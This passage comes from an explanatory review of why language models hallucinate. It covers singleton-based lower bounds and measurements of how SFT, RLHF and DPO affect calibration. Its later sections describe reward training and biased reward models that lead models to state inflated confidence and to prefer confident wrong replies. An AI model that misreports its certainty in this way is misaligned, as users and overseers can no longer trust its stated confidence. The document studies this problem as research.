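Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for random variation in the sample. The proof relies on a model's output not depending on answers it has never seen. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn after training, and on average the Is-It-Valid classifier does no better on them than a coin toss.

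The sampling term makes a big difference when there are few examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, the numbers for birthdays are:

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | −2.22 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 1,000 examples, the bound is −2.22, which is useless because an error rate can't be negative. The bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples. With 100 million, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

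A calibrated model can also come close to this minimum. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and 20% singletons, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be made much stronger for calibrated models in this setting.

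The same model shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If 10% of the answers in that text are abstentions, a calibrated language model abstains on 10% of the questions it has never seen and guesses on the rest. To avoid errors, it would have to abstain at a higher rate than in its training text, specifically on the questions it can't answer.

The theorem sets no minimum error rate for facts that the training text repeats. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of this work, gives the example of country capitals. Every capital appears many times in training data, so the singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. The 20% figure for birthdays is an illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus.

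### The 2024 theorem

The connection between singletons and hallucination comes from the paper by Kalai and Vempala, which appeared as a preprint in late 2023 and at a theory conference in 2024. They called facts that appear once "monofacts" and proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300·|facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Their theorem had no questions or abstentions. The model simply wrote documents, each containing at most one fact.

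They also used a stricter measure of miscalibration than δ. It groups statements into bins by the probability the model gives them, takes the total probability of each bin under the true text distribution, and spreads it evenly over the statements in that bin. It then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the result. Because it works on the meaning of statements rather than tokens, it would be impractical to compute for many real models.

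Kalai and colleagues present their 2025 theorem as a generalisation that adds prompts and "I don't know" responses. It also improves the bound for birthdays. With 364 false dates for every true one, the third term of the older bound is 300/364, or 0.82, so the older theorem is uninformative unless more than 82% of the birthdays are monofacts. The 2025 version replaces this term with 2/364. The older bound suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

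### An experiment with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They started with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 statements sampled from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model hallucinates by joining real pairs into a false statement. They varied the monofact rate by changing how unevenly the statements were repeated.

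The share of generated statements that were hallucinations rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when there were no monofacts to about 50% when every fact was a monofact. For a calibrated model, the minimum when every fact was a monofact would have been close to 100%. The lower rate is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns say they used the theorem's inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly.

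They then held the monofact rate fixed and made the models miscalibrated on purpose. Giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training statements, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

The next experiment used four older neural models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography had seven attributes, including a birth date, a college and an employer. In T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Errors on direct questions stayed at about their earlier level in that run, but kept falling slowly in the run without repetition.

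The same late repetition made hallucination worse in both GPT-2 models. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8–10% in those models but had no lasting effect in the T5 models, and repetition at both stages helped neither family. The difference matters because most current language models share GPT-2's decoder-only design. These results are compatible with the theorem, which implies that a low error rate requires miscalibration when monofacts are common, but doesn't imply that every kind of miscalibration lowers the error rate.

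Miao and Kearns warn that some of the improvement may also come from a model writing the repeated facts more often. Their work supports the link between monofacts and hallucination in small models with artificial data, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in the pretraining of a modern system. The work is also not entirely independent of the theory, since the reviewers listed in the paper, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, share the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

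### Avoiding errors makes a model worse at matching text

If a calibrated model must err on facts it can't learn, then a model that never errs on them can't be calibrated. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Some loss of calibration after post-training is therefore desirable. But calibration here means a match between the model's output and its training text, and a large δ can come from very different behaviour. Consider three ways to respond to questions about birthdays that are missing from the training data, when the training text always gives a date:

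| Response | Wrong answers | δ | Gap between confidence and accuracy on the dates given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, each with probability 1/365 | 99.7% | 0 | 0 |
| One date, with probability 1 | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| "I don't know", with probability 1 | 0% | 1 | No dates given |

A model that always abstains and a model that always asserts one date with certainty are almost equally miscalibrated as measured by δ. Abstaining removes every error. The second model's certainty removes no errors and hides how uncertain the answer is. Only the second model is overconfident in the sense that ECE measures.

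A model could therefore differ greatly from its training text and still be well calibrated about the answers it gives. Suppose it answers only when it is at least 90% sure, and is right as often as its confidence implies. It abstains much more than people do in ordinary text, so δ is large, but users can still rely on its stated confidence. The theorem does not imply that post-training must make a model overconfident.

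Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. They describe the charts as consistent with their theory and note that the charts come from a multiple-choice test. The charts measure the model's confidence in the answer letters A to D, so more frequent abstention can't explain the change.

The conflict between calibration and never erring also disappears when valid statements are learnable. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the bound against a model that picks uniformly among all valid statements, assuming that there are more false statements than valid ones. This model never errs, and its δ is zero. The bound allows this because the model's probabilities perfectly separate valid statements from errors,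 so err_iiv is also zero. A model that gives only correct capitals therefore needn't be miscalibrated, and the *Nature* conclusion is too broad unless limited to subjects where the training data leave gaps.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorems assume training text without errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the model's error rate, since a base model reproduces some of them, but they don't treat this formally. A small change to their proof shows that false text can't weaken the result much. If a fraction η of the training text is false, the term 2·err_iiv shrinks at worst to (1 − η)·2·err_iiv. With 5% false text, a term of 0.20 would shrink to 0.19 at worst.

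The assumption that the set of plausible strings is finite is also mild, because any limit on length makes it true. The threshold 1/|E| depends on which strings count as plausible, but the bound still holds if nonsense is possible and counts as an error. The singleton theorem also requires each answer to have only one wording, as when a question specifies the date format. Kalai and colleagues also expect, but do not prove, that more wordings would mean more hallucinations.

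The assumption of arbitrary facts is much more restrictive, because it means that known facts carry no information about unknown ones. That is close to true of birthdays but not of most knowledge. Kalai and Vempala mention people with predictable lunch habits, whose meals a model could often guess correctly. They also point out that real facts overlap, since someone who ate at a restaurant last Tuesday has eaten there at some point. Arithmetic follows rules, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get it wrong.

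Invented references to books and articles have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Authors publicise their work, so most references appear many times, on web pages, on CVs and in other papers, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. If so, looking references up in a database should help, even if the database was built only from the training text. The singleton rate sets a minimum for errors from one cause, so it can't predict the overall error rate.

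### When the text itself is wrong

Common misconceptions are harder to deal with than unknown birthdays. Suppose 80% of the passages about a subject repeat a false claim and the rest correct it. A base model that matches these frequencies gives the false claim a probability of 80%. Its log loss is as low as possible and its calibration error δ is zero, but its most likely answer is wrong.

For an unknown birthday, the model gives each date a tiny probability, so a system could use low confidence as a signal to abstain. That signal is missing for the misconception. The model's probabilities reflect what people write, and because most of them repeat the false claim, a rule such as "answer only above 75%" would let it through.

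The same model could still look calibrated on a broad test. If 80% of the text supports each of a set of claims, and 80% of those claims are true, then the model's 80% confidence is right on average. The other 20% are misconceptions, and the same model would look severely overconfident on a test that included only those. Good average calibration against the truth therefore depends on the share of people who agree with a claim being about the same as the share of such claims that are true.

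The lower bounds don't cover falsehoods that a model learns from its training text, because they assume that the text is true. Kalai and colleagues call this case "garbage in, garbage out". They cite evidence that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can do so because it adds information from other sources, such as the judgement of people who know that the common claim is false.

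### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several writers have claimed that hallucination can't be eliminated, including Xu and colleagues in their 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Kalai and Vempala say in their introduction that they are not making this claim, though their paper's title suggests it. Their theorem applies to calibrated models, and models can lose calibration in post-training.

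Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. A model can also avoid errors on problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a message without the key, by declining to answer.

A fixed database with a calculator disproves the strongest form of the claim, that every language model must hallucinate. But such a system is far less useful than a general assistant, and the example doesn't show that a broad system can avoid errors without becoming much less helpful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025). For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or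 fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

A model can always avoid stating falsehoods by answering less, but how much useful information it loses depends on how well its confidence separates its wrong answers from its right ones. The simulation by Yona and colleagues showed that good calibration alone doesn't keep that loss small.

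## What has been measured after post-training

The claim that post-training harms calibration goes back largely to two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They show GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, tested on a subset of MMLU's four-option exam questions. Confidence is measured as the token probability of each answer letter. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which is close to perfect, and the post-trained model had 0.074.

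The second figure, an ECE of 0.074, probably understates GPT-4's overconfidence, because the charts treat all four letters of a question as separate forecasts. Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter 90% and splits the other 10% equally among the remaining three. If the chosen letter is right 75% of the time, the model is overconfident about it by 15 percentage points. Each remaining letter gets 3.3% and is right 8.3% of the time, a gap of only 5 points. The ECE over all four letters is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075, almost the same as GPT-4's. GPT-4 could therefore have been overconfident by about 15 percentage points in the answers it would actually give.

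The charts cover one model and one kind of question, with single-token answers. The second chart is labelled "ppo", for proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for RLHF. But it shows the end result of post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any earlier supervised fine-tuning.

In the same report, OpenAI found that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Before RLHF, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. (OpenAI notes that it had not checked the RLHF data for overlap with the test.) So a model can become more accurate on one test while its confidence becomes less reliable on another.

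Calibration can also differ a lot between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured it on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of answers with a similar probability. To isolate the effect of post-training, a study therefore has to compare the same model before and after it.

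### Tuned models that answer in their own words

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured the semantic confidence of post-trained models and found that many were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. By this measure, a model is overconfident when it keeps giving the same wrong answer, even if the wording changes.

Overconfidence can produce a larger calibration error on harder questions. A model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples has a semantic confidence of 1. If it does this on every question, its calibration error equals its error rate, which is the maximum for an overconfident model. It is overconfident by 0.6 on a dataset where its accuracy is 40%, but by only 0.05 where its accuracy is 95%. Apart from this limit, accuracy had little relation to calibration error among the overconfident models. A stronger assistant can therefore look better calibrated on an easy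 test simply because it makes few mistakes.

The Apple paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which describes the damage from reinforcement learning as systematic. When the tuned models reasoned step by step, they were overconfident on the competition-level maths problems and underconfident on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The prompts also differed slightly between base models, which were given five example questions, and tuned models, which were given the examples plus explicit instructions about the answer format. This is a sensible way to get comparable answers, but the prompt changed along with the model.

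A smaller comparison in the same paper covers the base model Mistral-7B and two assistants built from it. Zephyr SFT had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Zephyr DPO had SFT followed by DPO. When the models answered in full sentences, Zephyr DPO was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were much closer to calibrated.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts this result, since only DPO departs from log loss. The result is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated base and tuned models, since all three models share the same pretraining. But it comes from one lineage of 7-billion-parameter models, and the DPO version also had more training than the SFT version.

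### Six newer models on one exam

Tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's, while base models don't. A difference in calibration between the two could therefore come from the template rather than from post-training. To separate these effects, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the tuned versions of six open models with and without the template.

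The researchers measured calibration on MMLU questions using the token probabilities of the answer letters. Assistants often begin with a word such as "Sure", which would distort a measurement of the first token, so the researchers began each reply with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of A to D for the next token. The table gives the ECE of each version. The last column shows the error rate in the chat format, which equals the ECE of a model that has the same accuracy but is always certain.

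| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, chat template | Error rate in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

All six tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions, even without the chat template. On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, and the template added another 1.1. The average Brier score still got worse, from 0.15 for the base models to 0.23 for the tuned models with the template. The Brier score doesn't use bins, so this result doesn't depend on how the researchers chose them.

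The last column suggests that a model's family matters more than its size. The two tuned Gemma models are about as overconfident as their accuracy allows, because they give nearly all the probability to one letter on nearly every question, right or wrong. The Llama models reach only a little over half of that maximum. Within each family, the two sizes are close by this measure, although the larger model always has the lower ECE. Differences in developers' post-training methods probably explain some of the gap between families, but the experiment doesn't test this.

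Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues state that they scored all four options, as OpenAI did, but their figures appear to cover only the chosen answer. They report a Brier score of 0.42 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, and a model with its 58% accuracy could not have scored above 0.36 if they had averaged over four options. If the figures do cover only the chosen answer, they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.

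The test also seems to have been small. Of the 18 reported accuracies, 15 match multiples of 1/285 after rounding, which suggests the test had 285 questions. With so few questions split into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, so this test can't distinguish most of the base models from perfectly calibrated ones. The increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are far too large to be noise, but the increase for Llama 3.1 70B could be noise.

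### Asking the same models how sure they are

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured three signals that require a second question about a given answer. One was P(True), the model's probability that the answer is true. The others were two kinds of stated confidence, a percentage and a phrase from a seven-step scale running from "very low" to "very high". These are the average ECEs over the six models:

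| Signal | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the chat format, every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base version on all three signals. The chat template had a less consistent effect. With P(True), it improved calibration for three tuned models and worsened it for the other three.

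The large errors for stated confidence need careful interpretation because the researchers asked the models about all four options of each question in turn, so three quarters of the answers shown were wrong. A model that always stated 90% would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test. If it were asked only about answers it had chosen itself, and 75% of those were right, its ECE would be 0.15. The absolute values are therefore a poor guide to how far a user can trust a stated confidence, but the comparison between base and tuned versions is still fair.

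The base models were also poorly calibrated when they stated a percentage, with an average ECE of 0.39. The finding that base models are well calibrated applies to their token probabilities and semantic confidence, and doesn't extend to the numbers they write when prompted to state their confidence.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the question and answer the same but moved the answer from the assistant's part of the conversation to the user's. The tuned models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's part, which the researchers call an ownership bias. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases, and average ECE was higher by 10, 18 and 26 points. (The paper writes these differences with a percent sign.)

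The name slightly overstates the result, because the models had not chosen most of the answers that the researchers placed in the assistant's turn. The experiment does show that where an answer appears in the conversation can change measured confidence as much as post-training does. Two studies that test the same tuned model with different chat layouts could therefore easily report different calibration errors.

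### Which stage does the damage

Studies disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. The main evidence against blaming reinforcement learning comes from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They post-trained the base model LLaMA-7B themselves, so they could measure calibration after each stage.

The researchers measured confidence by token probability on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answer letter on MMLU. For SFT, they compared two datasets cut to the same size. Alpaca consists of instructions and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. OpenAssistant consists of conversations that thousands of volunteers wrote.

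SFT generally worsened calibration, and more passes over the data worsened it further. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike, and an analysis of the replies' meanings found that Alpaca's were more tightly clustered. Training only a small set of added weights with LoRA limited the harm. Extra passes with LoRA often raised ECE by only about 0.001, while full fine-tuning visibly worsened calibration.

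They then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further increase in ECE, even after three passes. This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's two charts, which would look the same if SFT had caused all of GPT-4's loss of calibration and RLHF none.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment does not show that RLHF is generally harmless to calibration, because a heavier RLHF run, or one that started from a better calibrated model, might have given a different result. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and LoRA had protected calibration in their own SFT experiments. The comparison model, trained on Alpaca with full fine-tuning, was already the worst calibrated. The preferences came from GPT-4 ranking the replies of three models, not from people.

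The harm from SFT is harder to reconcile with the Zephyr comparison, in which the SFT model remained fairly well calibrated. One possible explanation is overfitting. Repeated passes over a small set of similar examples can lower the log loss on those examples while raising it on unseen text, as happened with the overconfident image classifier of Guo and colleagues. Overfitting would explain why more varied data, fewer passes and LoRA all reduced the harm. Alpaca's replies also differ a lot from MMLU questions, so the log-loss argument may not apply to this test.

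*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test of the training objective because it compares SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on identical data, starting from the same version of Qwen3-4B. The tasks include yes-or-no questions, news classification, trivia and GSM8K. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

However, the starting model was already an assistant, so the experiment tested further training of a tuned model. Its DPO data was also unusual. Preference data usually comes from a person choosing between two plausible replies, but here, for trivia and GSM8K, the preferred reply was the correct answer and the rejected one was an empty string. For classification, the rejected reply was a randomly chosen wrong label.

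The Allen Institute for AI released a version of Tülu 3, its open family of assistants, after each training stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the 8-billion-parameter model from its Llama 3.1 base through SFT, DPO and RLVR, along with a similar series built on Mistral. The number of high-confidence errors grew by up to 13.7 times over preference training and RLVR. In Tülu 3, it rose from 258 after SFT to 621 after DPO. First-token probabilities also became more concentrated at every stage.

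A model can make more confident errors after post-training without becoming worse calibrated. Suppose a base model gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.92, and a tuned model gives 1,000 answers with the same average. If 8% are wrong in both cases, the number of confident errors rises from 8 to 80, but both models are perfectly calibrated at that level of confidence. The increase still matters to users, who will see more errors that look certain.

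*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests a method of correcting confidence on DPO versions of Tülu, OLMo 2 and Mistral, and describes all of them as notably overconfident. Because that overconfidence made the models suitable for the test, they can't be used to estimate how common overconfidence is among DPO models in general.

The evidence that DPO harms calibration is fairly consistent, although most of it comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. SFT can leave calibration mostly intact or damage it, depending on the data and the amount of training. The evidence that RLHF with a reward model trained on human comparisons harms calibration is limited, given how often this is claimed. Most comparisons of base models with finished assistants can't show which training stage caused the change in calibration.

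### Where tuning helps

Post-training sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) evaluates 41 open models on intent classification, the task of sorting a user's message by what the user wants. Among eight pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version was worse calibrated in five and better calibrated in three. The confidence score was an approximation of the model's confidence in the label. These are the three pairs that improved:

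| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |

The base models in these pairs were badly calibrated. The task was zero-shot (the prompt contained no solved examples), and Kadavath and colleagues had found that such examples improve the calibration of base models. A base model may not treat the prompt as a choice from a list of labels. Tuning can then improve calibration by training the model to follow such instructions.

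Both this study and the MMLU study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. On the exam questions, its base version had an ECE of 0.07 and its tuned version 0.12 or 0.17, depending on the template. On intent classification, the base version had an ECE of 0.40 and the tuned version 0.33. Post-training therefore raised the error on one task and lowered it on the other, and the difference between the tasks was larger than either change. The lack of examples can't fully explain that difference, because the MMLU prompts had no solved questions either. Exam questions with lettered options are common on the web, so a base model has probably seen many more of them than lists of intents.

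Zhu and colleagues also found that, on MMLU, the models trained on OpenAssistant, and those trained on Alpaca with LoRA, were better calibrated after one pass through the data than the original LLaMA. They suggest this was because the models had become better at following instructions. With full fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, calibration then worsened quickly in later passes. The same training can therefore improve calibration as the model learns the format and worsen it as the model fits the data too closely, so the result depends on when training stops.

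Apple's tuned models are underconfident on GSM8K, probably because, as with the base models, the majority answer is nearly always right even when many individual solutions are wrong. This is an exception to the rule that tuned models are overconfident in the majority answer, but it doesn't mean that a single reply should be trusted more than the model's confidence suggests.

Differences in signal and format explain many of the conflicting results, but not all. On intent classification, calibration got worse in five of the eight model pairs and better in three, even though the confidence score was the same. Two of the three that improved are from the Qwen2.5 family, so the post-training recipe may matter, but nobody has varied the recipe at this scale while holding everything else constant.

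### What is known about frontier models

The most capable models are mostly missing from this evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models, though all nine reports gave results for dozens of other benchmarks. The nine included both closed models and open ones such as Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. The paper names OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an earlier exception that later releases did not follow, and cites the same report as its source for the statement that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even as accuracy improves.

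Outsiders can still measure some things about a closed assistant. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence (before the paper's statistical correction) of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. GPT-4o could be right on all of the questions where its confidence was 1.0, but if it is wrong on some, the raw score doesn't distinguish those answers from the correct ones.

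Any model that can follow a prompt can state its confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, asks models to do so with each answer, so testers can compute a calibration error even for closed models. This error should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that is highly confident in all its answers will have a much larger error on a very hard test than on an easy one. A falling calibration error might mean only that the model now answers more questions correctly.

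None of these measurements can show what post-training did to a closed model, because that requires comparing the model with its base version, and the leading companies don't release the base versions of their frontier models. If a current assistant is overconfident, an outsider can't tell whether post-training caused the problem, made an existing one worse or reduced it, or which stage was responsible.

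The open pairs are only a partial substitute, because the largest models in the Apple and MMLU comparisons have about 70 billion parameters and results differ between families even at similar sizes. GPT-4's charts date from 2023, when RLHF was the main form of reinforcement learning for assistants, and RLVR has since become an important part of training. A company with access to its own base models could settle the question for each release by repeating OpenAI's 2023 test, preferably with free-form answers and stated confidence as well as answer letters.

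## How reward training raises confidence, and whether the uncertainty can be recovered

Log loss is lowest when a model gives each answer the probability that it is right, but a reward for right answers is highest when the model always gives its best guess. Suppose a model can't usefully tell apart a large group of questions. On each one it gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and those answers are right that often. If the model samples from these probabilities, it is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore favours always giving the first answer, which leaves the model with a semantic confidence of 1 in answers that are right 60% of the time.

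The expected reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all answers y, where π(y) is the probability the model gives to y and r(y) is the average reward for y. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the answer with the highest average reward. Scoring a forecast by its absolute difference from the outcome encourages exaggeration for the same reason.

The argument applies to questions whose answers the model can't learn. If training repeats a question, the reward teaches the model the right answer, and high confidence is justified. The model is overconfident on new questions of the same kind, where it has learned to be confident in its leading answer but not to recognise when that answer is wrong.

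### The optimum with a penalty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from, measured by KL divergence. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_base(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_base(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

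J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π = π*. In practice the starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so π_base stands for the fine-tuned model rather than a pure base model.

DPO is built on the same equation. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward implied by a DPO model as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the starting model. This is the formula above without the constant β·log Z, which cancels when DPO compares two replies to the same prompt.

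In the three-answer example, the average rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.6·e⁶ ≈ 242, 0.3·e³ ≈ 6.0 and 0.1·e¹ ≈ 0.27, so the first answer gets about 97.5% of the probability. It is still right 60% of the time. Other values of β give the following results:

| β | Probability of the first answer | How often it is right | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
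| No reward training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy and overconfidence rise together, even though the model has learned nothing new about any question. Someone who reads one reply is better off with the tuned model, as long as they don't rely on its confidence. A weaker penalty makes both effects larger, and no finite penalty removes the overconfidence in this example. A reward that also depends on the model's reported uncertainty could change this.

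According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) attributes the poor calibration of aligned models to "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences leads a model to ignore alternative answers that may be correct. Xiao and colleagues propose further fine-tuning to restore calibration.

### Preference pairs with only one label

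DPO can push probabilities further than the preferences justify. Its loss for a pair of replies is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant, and Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one. *The Alignment Paradox* points out that the slope of this loss with respect to Δ, −β·σ(−βΔ), is negative for every finite Δ, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum.

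This happens because each pair normally has one label, which the loss treats as certain. If the data contained the same pair several times and people preferred the first reply 60% of the time, the loss would have a minimum at σ(βΔ) = 0.6. But even then, with β = 0.1, reaching that minimum would multiply the odds of the first reply by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

A growing gap between two replies doesn't by itself make a model more confident about unrelated facts. *The Alignment Paradox* argues that a model without the relevant knowledge will lower the loss by making its final-layer scores more extreme, and tests this by training Mistral-7B for ten passes over the preference data. On 22,267 trivia questions, the number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

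A modified loss stops rewarding the gap beyond a cap, which is lower where the starting model is uncertain. This loss reduced the errors after eight passes to 1,559 and kept accuracy at 47.6%. After one pass, however, it had removed only 2.4% of the high-confidence errors. The expected calibration error (ECE) still rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 without the cap. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the gap. Unlimited growth is therefore a hazard of long training, but it explains little of the overconfidence already present after one pass.

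### Reward models that favour confident wording

The derivation takes the reward as given. If the reward model also scores confident language higher, training will change how confident a model says it is as well as how widely its answers vary. Leng and colleagues tested whether existing reward models score confident language higher.

The first comparison tested two open models, Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF with PPO, and Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each version answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Before reward training, the SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the reward-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top.

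They then tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") reply. They added a line to each reply stating a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two replies were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the reply was chosen or rejected. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

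This shows that the reward models are biased, but not that the bias made the trained models overconfident. The researchers' own training runs give better evidence. Plain PPO used ordinary prompts, so the model seldom had reason to state a confidence that the reward model could favour. In another run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the same biased reward model graded the replies. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly. The last two columns show results for the proposed remedies.

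| Test | SFT | Plain PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

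Plain PPO lowered the ECE here on four of the six tests, and on five when the same model reasoned step by step, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B answering directly, PPO raised the ECE on five of the six tests, by at most 0.017.

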